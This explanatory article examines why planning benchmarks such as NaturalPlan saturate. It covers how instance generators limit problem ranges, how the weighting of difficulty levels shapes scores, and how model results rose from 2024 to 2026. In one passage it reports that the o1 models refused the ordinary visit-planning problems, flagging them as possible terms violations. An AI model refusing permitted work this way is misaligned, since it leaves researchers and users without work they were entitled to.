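# Why planning benchmarks such as NaturalPlan saturate, and how a narrow range of test problems inflates apparent reasoning ability

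## What does a planning benchmark measure, and when is it saturated?

A planning benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to measure how well AI systems plan. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Developers want models that can book a trip or run an errand on a computer, and to do that a model has to plan, or work out a course of action before it acts.

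Three benchmarks come up often in this research. *NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) is a Google DeepMind test of trip planning, meeting planning and calendar scheduling in plain language. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turns puzzles from the automated-planning community, such as stacking blocks and delivering parcels, into text for language models. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) requires models to build complete itineraries of three to seven days from a database of flights, hotels and restaurants while keeping to a budget.

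When NaturalPlan was released, no model reached 50% on any of its three tasks. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found it "already saturated by the base models", meaning ordinary language models without the planning software that the paper adds. How much can be learned about the models from this result depends on the problems in the test, and therefore on how they were made.

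### From generator to solve rate

An instance is one concrete problem in a benchmark. In one of NaturalPlan's calendar instances, Gerald and Melissa need to meet for half an hour on Monday between 9:00 and 17:00, as early as possible. Gerald is busy from 10:30 to 11:00, 12:00 to 14:00 and 14:30 to 15:00. Melissa is busy from 9:00 to 9:30, 10:00 to 11:00 and 12:30 to 16:00. Of the sixteen half-hour slots, both are free for five, and the earliest starts at 9:30.

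Zheng and colleagues produced the thousand scheduling problems, or instances, with a generator, a program that draws values at random within set limits. The numbers it controls, called instance parameters, are how many people must attend, how full each calendar is, and how many days the meeting may fall on. The limits and the draws together determine the instance distribution, meaning which instances the benchmark contains and how often each kind occurs.

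The people who build a benchmark choose its distribution of problems. Valmeekam and colleagues note that whoever writes a PlanBench generator can build any distribution into it. TravelPlanner, by Xie and colleagues, has 1,225 requests in nine groups, which combine trips of three, five or seven days with three levels of added demands. It therefore doesn't test planning for trips longer than seven days.

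Researchers then give the instances to a model, and a scoring program marks each answer right or wrong. Some scoring programs accept only the one reference answer (exact match), and others accept any answer that meets all the stated conditions (a constraint check). The solve rate is the share of instances that the model answers correctly. If the instances fall into k kinds, for example by number of people, it breaks down as

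solve rate = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

where each w is the share of instances of one kind and each a is the model's solve rate on that kind. The model determines the a's. The benchmark's authors determine the w's, including a weight of zero for every kind they left out.

How a benchmark weights its difficulty levels can affect the score more than the model does. *MindTopo* (2026), a test of reasoning about topological space, includes planning tasks at several levels of difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 81.87% of the planning episodes on the Easy level and 17.73% on the Hard level. Its overall planning average was 49.80%, exactly midway between the two. If *MindTopo* had included only the Easy level, the same model would have looked like a fairly good planner, and readers could not have told from the score how it would do on harder problems.

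### Classical planning and scheduling

"Planning" covers two rather different kinds of problem here. The first, classical planning, means finding a sequence of actions that leads from an initial state to a goal. A problem specifies both of these and a domain, which lists the available actions and the facts that can be true or false. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can occur, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

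Suppose a blue block sits on an orange one and you want the orange one on top. You can hold only one block at a time. The plan is to lift the blue block off, put it down, pick up the orange block and place it on the blue one, so the plan length is four actions. Each action changes which actions are possible next. For example, you cannot pick up the orange block while you are holding the blue one.

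Finding half an hour for Gerald and Melissa to meet is a constraint satisfaction problem, which means choosing values for one or more variables so that every stated condition holds. Here the only variable is the starting time, and the calendars don't change during the search. NaturalPlan's trip planning has the same form. The variables are the cities for each day, and the conditions are the length of each stay, any fixed dates, and a direct flight between each city and the next.

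In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) argue that many benchmarks with "planning" in their titles, including NaturalPlan and TravelPlanner, really test scheduling, which is easier. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, and in the worst case even the shortest plan can be too long to write down. Scheduling problems are NP-hard, so finding a timetable may take very long, but anyone can check a proposed one quickly. This comparison concerns worst cases and does not hold for every test. The paper notes that deciding whether a plan exists takes only polynomial time in the block-stacking and parcel-delivery domains.

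Scheduling and working out long chains of actions are both called planning, partly because people use the word loosely in everyday speech, as when they plan meetings and trips. *PLANET* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of planning benchmarks, also supports the broad usage. It counts a task as planning if it involves modelling states, reasoning about outcomes, pursuing a goal, and constructing a sequence or policy within constraints, and it lists scheduling as one of seven groups that qualify. The broad usage causes problems only when someone treats a good scheduling score as evidence of the ability to plan long chains of actions.

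That inference can fail badly. La Malfa and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 three times on fifty problems per task. It solved 82.9% of NaturalPlan's calendar problems but only 21.3% of PlanBench's warehouse problems and 7.3% of a parcel-delivery task with disguised wording. Gemini-3-flash scored above 90% on all three tasks. GPT-5.4 also solved only 5.3% of the trip-planning problems, which are constraint satisfaction like the calendar problems, so whether a problem is constraint satisfaction does not reliably predict whether a model can solve it.

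Even within classical planning, a single score may combine several abilities. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) uses eight component tasks, such as judging whether an action is possible in a given state or whether a plan reaches its goal, and argues that these tasks draw on two distinct abilities.

### What reasoning models do differently

Earlier language models began answering at once, producing one fragment of text after another, so the time they took depended on the length of the answer and not on the difficulty of the question. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. For Gerald and Melissa, it can check each slot in turn against both calendars and drop the ones that clash.

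OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was an early example. OpenAI did not disclose the details, but Valmeekam and colleagues guessed that o1 combined reinforcement learning (training by reward) on chains of reasoning with a procedure that adjusts the amount of computation to the question. The timings fit the second part of this guess. The preview version of o1 took about 40 seconds on average for an ordinary block-stacking problem, and 111 seconds when random strings replaced the familiar words.

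*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026) offers some evidence on how much of the gain comes from planning and how much from knowing more. Its task requires a model to get from one Wikipedia article to another by following links. Among open-source models without reasoning training, a separate test of world knowledge predicted success well. Reasoning models did not follow this pattern, and success rates differed by up to 20 percentage points at similar levels of knowledge. The paper suggests reasoning training as an explanation for the gap, which seems right to me only as a hypothesis that has yet to be confirmed.

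Long written chains of reasoning are also becoming less common. OpenAI reports in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model can solve problems with fewer written steps than its predecessor.

### When a benchmark is saturated

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its maximum that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, split this into two conditions, that the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and that they are close to the maximum. They call it stagnation when only the first condition holds. For example, five models stuck at 20% have stagnated, but a new training method may well separate them again.

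To measure how tightly the leaders cluster, they take the gap between the best and the fifth-best score, s₁ − s₅, and divide it by its standard error to get R. The index is then exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap sinks into the noise. The standard error is

√[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

for a test of n instances. Take a test of 1,000 instances on which the best model scores 98% and the fifth-best 97%. The index comes to 0.94, which falls in their "very high" band.

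The square root around n is unusual, since the textbook formula divides by n itself. It is meant to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the comparison. With plain n, the same two scores give an index of 0.13, which is "low". In the paper's sensitivity check on real data, the ranking of benchmarks barely changes between the two versions, but only 18.3% of benchmarks stay in the same band. The index is therefore good for comparing benchmarks but rather poor for judging whether any single one is saturated.

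By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. Greater age and smaller test sets were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Neither keeping the test questions private nor avoiding templates made a detectable difference. The regression did not include the range of problem sizes each benchmark covers, so it can't show whether a narrow range brings saturation sooner.

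Benchmarks outside planning saturate too. In September 2026, Epoch AI declared its research-level mathematics test, FrontierMath Tier 4, saturated. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the test, up from a best score of about 5% fourteen months earlier (量子位, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, 2026).

Developers often stop reporting scores on a test once it is saturated. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) documents this for two older tests, MMLU for general knowledge and MATH-500 for mathematics, but notes that developers may also omit scores because of cost or strategy.

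### Three readings of a near-perfect score

A model that solves 960 of 1,000 calendar instances may have mastered scheduling. Akhtar and colleagues argue that saturation is not bad in itself, and that on a valid, well-designed test it can mean that models can do the task. If the model has mastered scheduling, its solve rate should stay high on instances with more people or more days than the generator's original limits allowed.

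Or the model may have mastered only the range tested, solving meetings of every size the generator can draw but failing at twice that size. The table would look the same, because the larger meetings don't count toward the solve rate.

FrontierMath gives an idea of how sharp such a drop can be. In the month that Astra saturated Tier 4 with a score of 97.6%, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported that Astra had solved 2 of 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The comparison is imperfect because the Erdős problems require a computer-checkable proof on a budget of $300 each, and Astra solved five with more money and repeated attempts. Still, its Tier 4 score would have been a poor predictor of its performance on the Erdős problems.

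The third possibility is that the 40 misses are errors in the test. A reference answer can be wrong, or a problem can have two right answers when the scoring program accepts only one. In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam and colleagues show GPT-4 solving a block problem in six actions where the reference plan needs four. Their checker accepted the longer plan because it reached the goal, but exact-match scoring would have counted it as a failure.

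Such faults can be common even in a carefully made test. In June 2026, Epoch AI revised FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of its problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrections and 7 removals among the original 50 Tier 4 problems. If all 19 had wrong reference answers, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored 62%.

Errors in the test could explain the misses whether the 960 correct answers show mastery of scheduling or only of a limited range of problems. Finding such errors requires reading the misses one by one. Astra's 97.6%, for example, corresponds to 40 correct answers on the 41 Tier 4 problems that Epoch keeps private. 量子位 reports that each problem in the tier has now been solved by at least one model, so the one miss is probably Astra's mistake rather than a flaw in the problem. Reading answers can't distinguish the two kinds of mastery, so researchers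 need new instances from outside the old limits.

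## How were NaturalPlan's problems made, and what range do they cover?

NaturalPlan has 3,600 problems across three tasks: 1,600 involve planning a trip around Europe, 1,000 involve planning a day of visiting friends in San Francisco, and 1,000 involve scheduling a work meeting. Zheng and colleagues used a separate generator for each task.

The prompt, the text a model receives, contains all the information needed to solve the problem. For a trip, it lists direct flights between the cities, taken from Google Flights. For a day of visits, it lists driving times from Google Maps. For a work meeting, it lists everyone's appointments in the format a calendar tool might return, though the appointments are made up.

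Zheng and colleagues supplied all this because they wanted to measure planning separately from tool use. If a model had to look up flights itself, a wrong itinerary might come from a bad search rather than a bad plan. TravelPlanner in its full form requires such searches. Supplying the information makes wrong answers on NaturalPlan easier to interpret, but it removes much of the work of planning a real trip, which is finding the options. NaturalPlan's trips have no prices, departure times or sold-out flights.

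### Trips

The trip generator draws 3 to 10 cities from the 48 most visited in Europe. It also draws the trip's total length and a stay of 2 to 7 days for each city. It then ties some visits to particular days, for example to meet a friend in Paris from day 3 to day 5. Only direct flights are allowed, so each city must have a listed flight to the next.

In one of the paper's examples, a traveller has 14 days for London (4 days), Bucharest (5 days) and Reykjavik (7 days), and wants to meet a friend in Bucharest between day 10 and day 14. The only direct flights are London–Bucharest and Reykjavik–London, so London must come in the middle. That leaves two of the six possible orders, and Bucharest must come last for the traveller to meet the friend. The answer is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14.

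The three stays add up to 16 days, not 14, because a travel day counts towards both cities. For N cities with stays of d₁ to d_N days,

trip length = d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N − (N − 1)

The sample problems in the paper don't include this rule, so a model has to infer it from solved examples or from the fact that the numbers add up only if the rule applies. Under this rule, the limits on the number of cities and the length of each stay allow trips of 4 to 61 days.

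Zheng and colleagues added enough conditions to each trip-planning problem to leave only one solution, which makes scoring simple. A program extracts the day, origin and destination of every flight from the model's answer and marks the answer correct only if they all match the reference plan.

The trip problems are split evenly by number of cities, although the NaturalPlan paper describes that number as a random draw, which would normally give uneven counts. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on a search method for language models, reports 200 trips for each number of cities from 3 to 10. The overall solve rate for trips is therefore a plain average of the solve rates for the eight sizes.

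### Visits to friends

For the second task, the generator draws the names of 1 to 10 friends, a place in San Francisco for each, the hours each friend is there, and how long each visit must last. The visitor starts at a given place and time and tries to see as many friends as possible in one day. Lee and colleagues count 100 instances for each number of friends.

In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, you arrive in the South of Market district at 9:00 and want to meet three friends. John is at Nob Hill until 11:00, and you want to see him for 75 minutes. Joseph is at Alamo Square from 16:15 to 18:30, and you want to see him for 105 minutes. Andrew is at Haight-Ashbury from 16:30 to 18:15, and you want to see him for 30 minutes. You can easily see John in the morning, but you don't have time for both Joseph and Andrew. If you see Joseph first, you finish at 18:00 and have at most 15 minutes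 left for Andrew. If you see Andrew first, you finish at 17:00 and have at most 90 minutes left for Joseph.

So nobody can meet more than two friends that day. The reference plan includes John and Joseph, but meeting John and Andrew would be just as good. Zheng and colleagues don't describe any step that limits problems in this task to a single answer. Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues (2026) left the task out of their tests in *RunAgent*, a paper on a system that carries out plans step by step, because the task's problems have many correct answers.

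Unlike trip planning, this task also asks for the best plan, not just an acceptable one. A trip plan is correct if it meets every condition, but a day with six visits may break no rule and still be wrong because a better order would have allowed seven. Lee and colleagues' search method could stop as soon as it found a valid trip. On the visiting task, it had to continue until it reached its limit on attempts because it could not check whether a plan was the best possible.

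### Work meetings

The calendar generator has to place a single meeting of half an hour or an hour within working hours, which are 9:00 to 17:00 in the paper's examples. It builds each person's calendar by adding half-hour appointments at random until they fill a set number of hours, and then merges neighbouring appointments into blocks. It sets the hours so that half of the people are busy, with appointments for more than half of their working time, and the rest have light schedules. In the earlier example, Gerald has a light schedule, with three hours of appointments in an eight-hour day, and Melissa is busy, with five.

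Random calendars often leave several slots when everyone is free. Gerald and Melissa, for example, share five. To leave only one solution, Zheng and colleagues added either a request for the earliest possible meeting or a request to avoid a certain part of the day. Srivastava and colleagues found that some problems still have several valid answers, notably those with two people and one day.

The task has two main instance parameters, the number of people and the time horizon, meaning the stretch of days within which the meeting may fall. The generator varies them separately. In one subset the day is fixed and the number of people runs from 2 to 7. In the other there are always two people and the horizon runs from one to five working days. Srivastava and colleagues report ten groups of 100 instances, each with a fixed number of people and days, which gives the following coverage:

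| People | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 10 of the 30 possible combinations of numbers of people and days occur. A model could score 100% without finding a time for three people over two days, an ordinary office request. Half of the 1,000 problems involve only two people, and 600 cover a single day.

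Some combinations within NaturalPlan's stated limits are missing. It covers "up to seven people" and "up to five days," but it has no problems with seven people over five days. A reader could easily assume from the limits that it does. Its scores can't show whether adding people and days together is harder than adding either alone.

The problems also differ little in how full the calendars are. The generator always mixes busy and light schedules, so the benchmark has no separate group of problems in which everyone is busy.

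The search is also small, with at most 80 half-hour slots to check over five days. Lee and colleagues left the calendar task out of their experiments because it "can be solved by enumeration".

### What five models scored in 2024

Zheng and colleagues tested five models, all of which newer ones have since overtaken. Before each problem, the model saw five solved examples of the same task, which also showed it how to lay out its answer. The solve rates were:

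| Model | Trips | Visits to friends | Work meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.3% | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4 | 31.1% | 47.0% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.7% | 45.2% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 25.6% | 23.9% | 34.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.8% | 39.1% | 48.9% |

GPT-4o solved only 3.7% of the trip problems, about half as many as GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, even though it came second on both of the other tasks. Zheng and colleagues read ten of its failed plans. Seven used a flight that did not exist, and three broke a condition about dates. In one case, GPT-4o planned to fly straight from Helsinki to Florence, although the available flights connected both cities to Barcelona and not to each other.

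GPT-4o's low score on trips probably wasn't caused by exact-match grading, which can reject a good plan because of its layout. When Srivastava and colleagues retested GPT-4o, they used a language model to judge whether its answers were equivalent to the reference, and it solved 3.07% of the trips. GPT-5.4 was similarly uneven in La Malfa and colleagues' tests, scoring high on calendars and very low on trips. An average over NaturalPlan's three tasks would have hidden this weakness in both models.

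### How the scores fell with size

Each overall figure also averages very different results on small and large problems. All five models scored below 5% on trips with ten cities and below 10% on days with more than eight friends to meet. Scores fell much less on work meetings, whether Zheng and colleagues added people or days.

GPT-4 solved 47.0% of the visiting problems, an average in which each number of friends has the same weight. It scored below 10% at each of the two largest sizes, nine and ten friends, so its average for one to eight friends must have been above 56%. That would have been its overall score if the generator had stopped at eight friends. If the generator had gone on to twelve, and GPT-4 had stayed below 10% on the largest sizes, the overall score would have been below 41%.

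The ranges for trips and visits were well chosen for the models of 2024. They ran from problems that some models could often solve to problems that almost none could, so the results showed roughly where each model began to fail. The benchmark can't show this for a model that does well at ten cities or ten friends, because it has no larger problems.

The decline on calendar problems was harder to interpret from the start, because both of its curves cover only the edges of the table above. One is for increasing numbers of people with the meeting on a single day, and the other is for increasing numbers of days with two people. The table has no problems with both more than two people and more than one day, so the decline could be steeper there even though it is mild along both edges.

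### Asking models to check their work

Zheng and colleagues also tried to raise the trip scores by giving each model its own plan back and asking it to find and correct any errors. This lowered the scores of every model they tested. Scores fell more for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro than for GPT-3.5, and the paper suggests that stronger models may be overconfident when they correct themselves.

The published examples point to another possible cause. In one, GPT-4 checked a plan with five days in Helsinki, five in Barcelona and six in Florence, as the traveller had requested. These stays add up to 16 days, but they fit into the 14 available because each travel day counts for both cities. GPT-4 miscounted the total as 15, flagged it as over the limit and shortened two of the stays, which made the plan wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged day 5 for being both a day in Helsinki and the day of the flight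 to Barcelona, and produced a plan that visited Barcelona twice.

Both models' answers contradicted the rule for counting travel days. The prompt for planning a trip included five solved examples that followed this rule, but the prompt for checking a plan, as printed in the paper, included none. Some of the drop may therefore have occurred because the rule was unstated, rather than because the models can't check plans. The paper doesn't separate these two causes, and doing so would require repeating the experiment with the rule written out.

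### Giving models more examples

Gemini 1.5 Pro did much better when its prompt included more solved examples. Zheng and colleagues drew the examples from 80% of the instances and tested models on the remaining 20%, which for trips means 320 instances. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 2.7% of the trips with one example and 39.9% with 800. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did best with 20 examples and got worse with more. On work meetings, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept improving up to 400 examples and reached about 50%.

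Most of the rise from 2.7% to 39.9% came from the first few examples. In the main test, the same model had already solved 34.8% with five examples. The two figures come from different sets of instances, so the comparison is rough, but four additional examples seem to have added about 32 percentage points and the next 795 about five. Four examples are probably too few to teach a model to plan trips. More likely, they made the task clearer, including how to count days and write down flights. If so, the 2024 trip scores partly measured how well a model had understood these conventions.

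Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024) ran similar experiments on the trip and calendar tasks in *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* and saw the same pattern. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved with more examples, while GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash improved at first and then declined. This is weak confirmation, since both papers came from Google DeepMind in the same month.

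Bohnet and colleagues also tried giving a model more computation for each problem. They had Gemma 2 27B explore several lines of reasoning or debate its answers before settling on one. With few examples in the prompt, it could compete with GPT-4 and the Gemini models, which are considerably larger. On trip planning, the larger models all did better than Gemma once the prompt held more than four examples. Debate, which doesn't explicitly search through possible plans, worked about as well as a method that does. Bohnet and colleagues thought this suggested that writing out reasoning and considering several solutions may matter more than the exact procedure, which fits the later success of reasoning models.

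The 800 trip examples came from the same generator as the test instances and had the same range of 3 to 10 cities, so the gain doesn't show how models would do on trips with more than 10 cities. Zheng and colleagues did run one experiment across sizes, using five examples with either two cities fewer or two cities more than the problem to be solved. The smaller examples generally helped more, but GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did better with the larger ones on trips of five to eight cities.

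## How far have scores on NaturalPlan risen?

In 2024, the best scores on NaturalPlan were 48.9% for work meetings, 47.0% for visits to friends and 34.8% for trips. By 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had scored 93.0%, 84.4% and 98.4% on these tasks without outside help. Scores on work meetings passed 90% within four months, while scores on visits took more than a year to reach 80%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 still solves only about 5% of trips.

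The results in between are hard to compare, because researchers used different samples, prompts and scoring. Some also gave the model help, such as a program that checks each plan and lists its mistakes. Answering once is much harder than trying hundreds of times until a program finds no mistakes, so the scores below start with models that had no help.

### Work meetings

In October 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues found that o1-mini, the smaller of OpenAI's first two reasoning models, solved 94% of the calendar problems. To save money, they did not test the larger o1-preview, which usually did better than o1-mini.

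The paper reports a run on the entire test set but doesn't give the number of problems. The run cost $2.70, and elsewhere the paper puts the cost of o1-mini at $3.69 per hundred problems. So the set may have been much smaller than the full 1,000, unless calendar problems needed unusually little reasoning.

Models without reasoning training did much worse. GPT-4o solved 58.3% when Srivastava and colleagues tested it, and they quote 61.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash from an earlier paper. Zheng and colleagues had measured only 43.7% for GPT-4o in 2024. Zheng and colleagues used exact match, whereas Srivastava and colleagues had a language model judge the answers. The prompts or the version of GPT-4o may also have differed. GPT-4o's score differed by almost 15 points between the two papers, so a gap of that size between two models does not necessarily mean that one is better.

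Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) scored answers more leniently in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*. They drew 100 problems at random from each task, wrote out every condition by hand and accepted any answer that met them all. Their prompt included one example, which showed only the answer format. They report the scores only in a bar chart, but describe calendar scheduling as the easiest of their tasks and the only one on which reasoning models didn't quickly fail as the number of conditions grew.

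Newer models have not beaten o1-mini's 94%. In the 2026 tests by La Malfa and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash solved 93.0%, GPT-5-mini 88% and GPT-5.4 82.9%. Each score is an average of three runs of 50 problems, and GPT-5-mini checked the answers against the reference. Calendar problems with several valid answers but only one in the answer key could keep scores below 100% however good the models become.

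### Visits to friends

OpenAI's first reasoning models did not improve on GPT-4's 2024 score of 47.0% on visit-planning problems. When Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview and o1-mini, both refused to answer and flagged the prompts as possible violations of OpenAI's terms. Lee and colleagues did get answers from o1-preview, which solved 221 of 500 problems (44.2%).

The next large rise came with GPT-5. *MultiGA* (Ng, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a sample of 100 visiting problems, although the reported percentages fit 98 problems better. GPT-5 solved 77.5% without examples in the prompt and 80.6% with five. *MultiGA* counted a plan as correct if it included the right number of meetings.

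The same five examples lowered the score of Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, from 79.6% to 62.2%. It scored slightly higher than GPT-5 without the examples but much lower with them. In a preliminary experiment, Amonkar and colleagues also found that five solved examples usually didn't help models, whether or not they were reasoning models. Where examples did help on visits, it was mostly because the models then formatted their answers correctly.

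GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 85.3% and 84.4% in La Malfa and colleagues' tests. These scores are probably not a real improvement on GPT-5's. With 150 answers, chance alone can move a score by about six points either way, and the scoring adds more noise. When La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the score varied by 12 points for visits, 5.2 for work meetings and 2.0 for trips.

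Smaller models remain far behind on the visiting problems. GPT-5-mini solved only 24% of them, compared with 88% of the calendar problems. A model can do well on calendar problems without being able to plan visits, because a calendar problem requires checking a short list of slots, while a visiting problem requires choosing whom to see and in what order.

### Trips

The trip-planning scores for the o1 models and Gemini 1.5 Pro are not directly comparable. Valmeekam and colleagues tested the o1 models on 200 trips with ten cities each, the largest size in the benchmark, and reported 4% for o1-preview and 1% for o1-mini. They noted that both scores were below the previous best, set by Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Gemini's 34.8% was an average over trips of all sizes. On ten-city trips, Gemini had also scored below 5%.

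Lee and colleagues tested o1-preview on 320 trips of three to ten cities, and it solved 116 (36.2%). The same model scored 4% in another paper, and most of the difference probably comes from the sizes of the trips. On either measure, o1-preview was about as good as the best model of early 2024. Reasoning training had nearly doubled the best score on work meetings but barely changed the best score on trips.

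By 2026, the models' scores had diverged. Gemini 3 Flash solved 98.4% of the trip-planning problems in La Malfa and colleagues' tests, while GPT-5.4 solved 5.3% and GPT-5-mini 2%. Previously, no model had come close to Gemini's score without help.

Some papers still cite the older scores. *TREK* (2026), which presents a newer travel-planning test, repeats the 2024 finding that all models fall below 5% on ten-city trips. These trips make up an eighth of the full benchmark. If they made up the same share of La Malfa and colleagues' sample, Gemini 3 Flash solved at least 87% of them, even if every trip it missed had ten cities.

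### Models with a checker

The simplest way to help a model is to check its answer and let it try again. Valmeekam and colleagues used a program that tests each plan against the problem's conditions and sends any errors back to the model. The system answers only once the program finds no errors, so all its answers are correct, but it leaves some problems unanswered.

Four rounds of checking raised o1-preview's score on ten-city trips from 4% to 15.5% and o1-mini's from 1% to 3.5%. The cost for o1-preview rose from $131 to $535, and Valmeekam and colleagues stopped there because of the expense.

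GPT-4o-mini, which has no reasoning training, scored 97% on NaturalPlan's calendar problems when a checker reviewed its answers for up to 50 rounds, at a cost of $2.48. The stronger o1-mini scored lower and cost more with a single attempt. But most of the calendar problems cover one day, which has only 16 half-hour slots, so a model could try them all within 50 rounds. The 97% is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-4o-mini schedules.

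### Mind Evolution

Trips and visits have far too many possible plans for a model to try them all. Lee and colleagues' method, Mind Evolution, searches among them in a way modelled on natural selection. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes several plans for the same problem. A program deducts points for each broken condition, and on visits for each friend left out, and lists the faults in words.
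2. The model then plays two characters. A critic analyses the plan and its faults, and an author writes a better plan. They repeat this for a few turns.
3. For the next generation, the method picks up to five earlier plans, favouring those with high scores, and asks the model to combine them into a better one.
4. Four separate populations of plans develop in this way. The best plans are regularly copied from one population to the next, and every three generations the two weakest populations start again from the best plans found so far.

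The search runs for up to ten generations and produces at most 800 plans per problem. Lee and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small and cheap model, then tried the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro on the problems Flash could not solve.

| Method | Visits (500 problems) | Trips (320 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, one attempt | 20.8% | 20.6% |
| Up to 800 independent attempts | 69.4% | 77.2% |
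| Mind Evolution | 85.0% | 96.2% |
| Mind Evolution, then Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.4% | 100% |

Lee and colleagues held out the remaining problems while developing the method, and scores on these were almost the same, at 98.2% for visits and 99.6% for trips. Mind Evolution with Flash alone solved 87.5% of ten-city trips.

Independent attempts account for most of the gain. Flash couldn't reliably write correct plans for the visiting problems, but with hundreds of attempts and a program to pick the best plan, it could solve more than two thirds of them. The rest of the gain came from using feedback to correct mistakes. When Lee and colleagues tested the method on TravelPlanner with different parts removed, adding the program's written feedback raised the solve rate from 76.1% to 91.1%.

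The 98.4% came from a search and o1-preview's 44.2% from single answers, so the two scores are not a direct comparison of models. Mind Evolution called Flash 406 times per visiting problem on average. The search with Flash still cost only slightly more, at $0.52 per problem compared with $0.47 for one answer from o1-preview, and it solved almost twice as many problems. The problems passed on to Pro cost another $2.55 each.

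Mind Evolution's advantage came from the checking program. The program didn't contain the reference answers, so the search was not cheating. But someone had to turn every condition into code, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited to problems where this is possible. A person who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday rarely has such a program. The search's success also depends on the model. Ng and colleagues cite a score of 48.1% on trips for Mind Evolution with GPT-4o-mini, about half its score with Gemini.

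Ng and colleagues' own search method, MultiGA, raised GPT-5's score on visits from about 80% to 95%. This result is weaker evidence because the method's scoring step compares each plan with the reference answer and gives a match a perfect score, which ends the search. Someone planning a real day has no reference answer. The 95% is better read as the share of problems for which the search found a correct plan at some point.

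### Models that check themselves or use a solver

RunAgent, a system by Srivastava and colleagues, has GPT-4o list a problem's conditions and check each step of its work against them, instead of using a ready-made checker. GPT-4o can also write and run code. The system raised GPT-4o's score from 58.3% to 81.1% on scheduling work meetings and from 3.07% to 14.73% on planning trips. Without the condition checks, it scored 75.4% on work meetings, so most of the gain on that task came from other parts of the system.

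Another approach is to have the model translate the problem into a formal language and let a conventional solver find the answer. La Malfa and colleagues tried this with PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. GPT-5-mini's score on visits rose from 24% to 53.3%, but Gemini 3 Flash's scores barely changed, and GPT-5.4 lost a few points on visits and trips.

A solver finds a correct answer to whatever problem it receives, so the problem has to be translated correctly. Amonkar and colleagues tested models that wrote either ordinary Python programs or code for a solver called Z3. On NaturalPlan's three tasks and a set of logic puzzles, reasoning models did worse by writing code than by answering directly in 12 of 16 cases. Most of the faulty programs the researchers sampled stated a condition wrongly, such as the hours for a meeting.

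A model given a solver sometimes doesn't use it. DeepSeek-R1 occasionally worked out a whole itinerary in its reasoning and then wrote a program that only printed the result. In those cases the score measures the model alone, though the experiment was meant to test the solver.

### The scores side by side

The table gives the main results since 2024. A dash means that the researchers did not report a score.

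| Model | Help | Study | Problems | Work meetings | Visits | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five models | none | Zheng and colleagues | full tasks | 48.9% | 47.0% | 34.8% |
| o1-mini | none | Valmeekam and colleagues | 200 ten-city trips; meetings not stated | 94% | refused | 1% |
| o1-preview | none | Valmeekam and colleagues | 200 ten-city trips | – | refused | 4% |
| o1-preview | none | Lee and colleagues | 500 visits, 320 trips | – | 44.2% | 36.2% |
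| GPT-4o | none | Srivastava and colleagues | full tasks | 58.3% | – | 3.07% |
| GPT-5 | none | Ng and colleagues | about 100 | – | 77.5–80.6% | – |
| GPT-5-mini | none | La Malfa and colleagues | 3 runs of 50 | 88% | 24% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | none | La Malfa and colleagues | 3 runs of 50 | 82.9% | 85.3% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | none | La Malfa and colleagues | 3 runs of 50 | 93.0% | 84.4% | 98.4% |
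| GPT-4o-mini | checker | Valmeekam and colleagues | not stated | 97% | – | – |
| o1-preview | checker | Valmeekam and colleagues | 200 ten-city trips | – | – | 15.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro | search and checker | Lee and colleagues | 500 visits, 320 trips | – | 98.4% | 100% |
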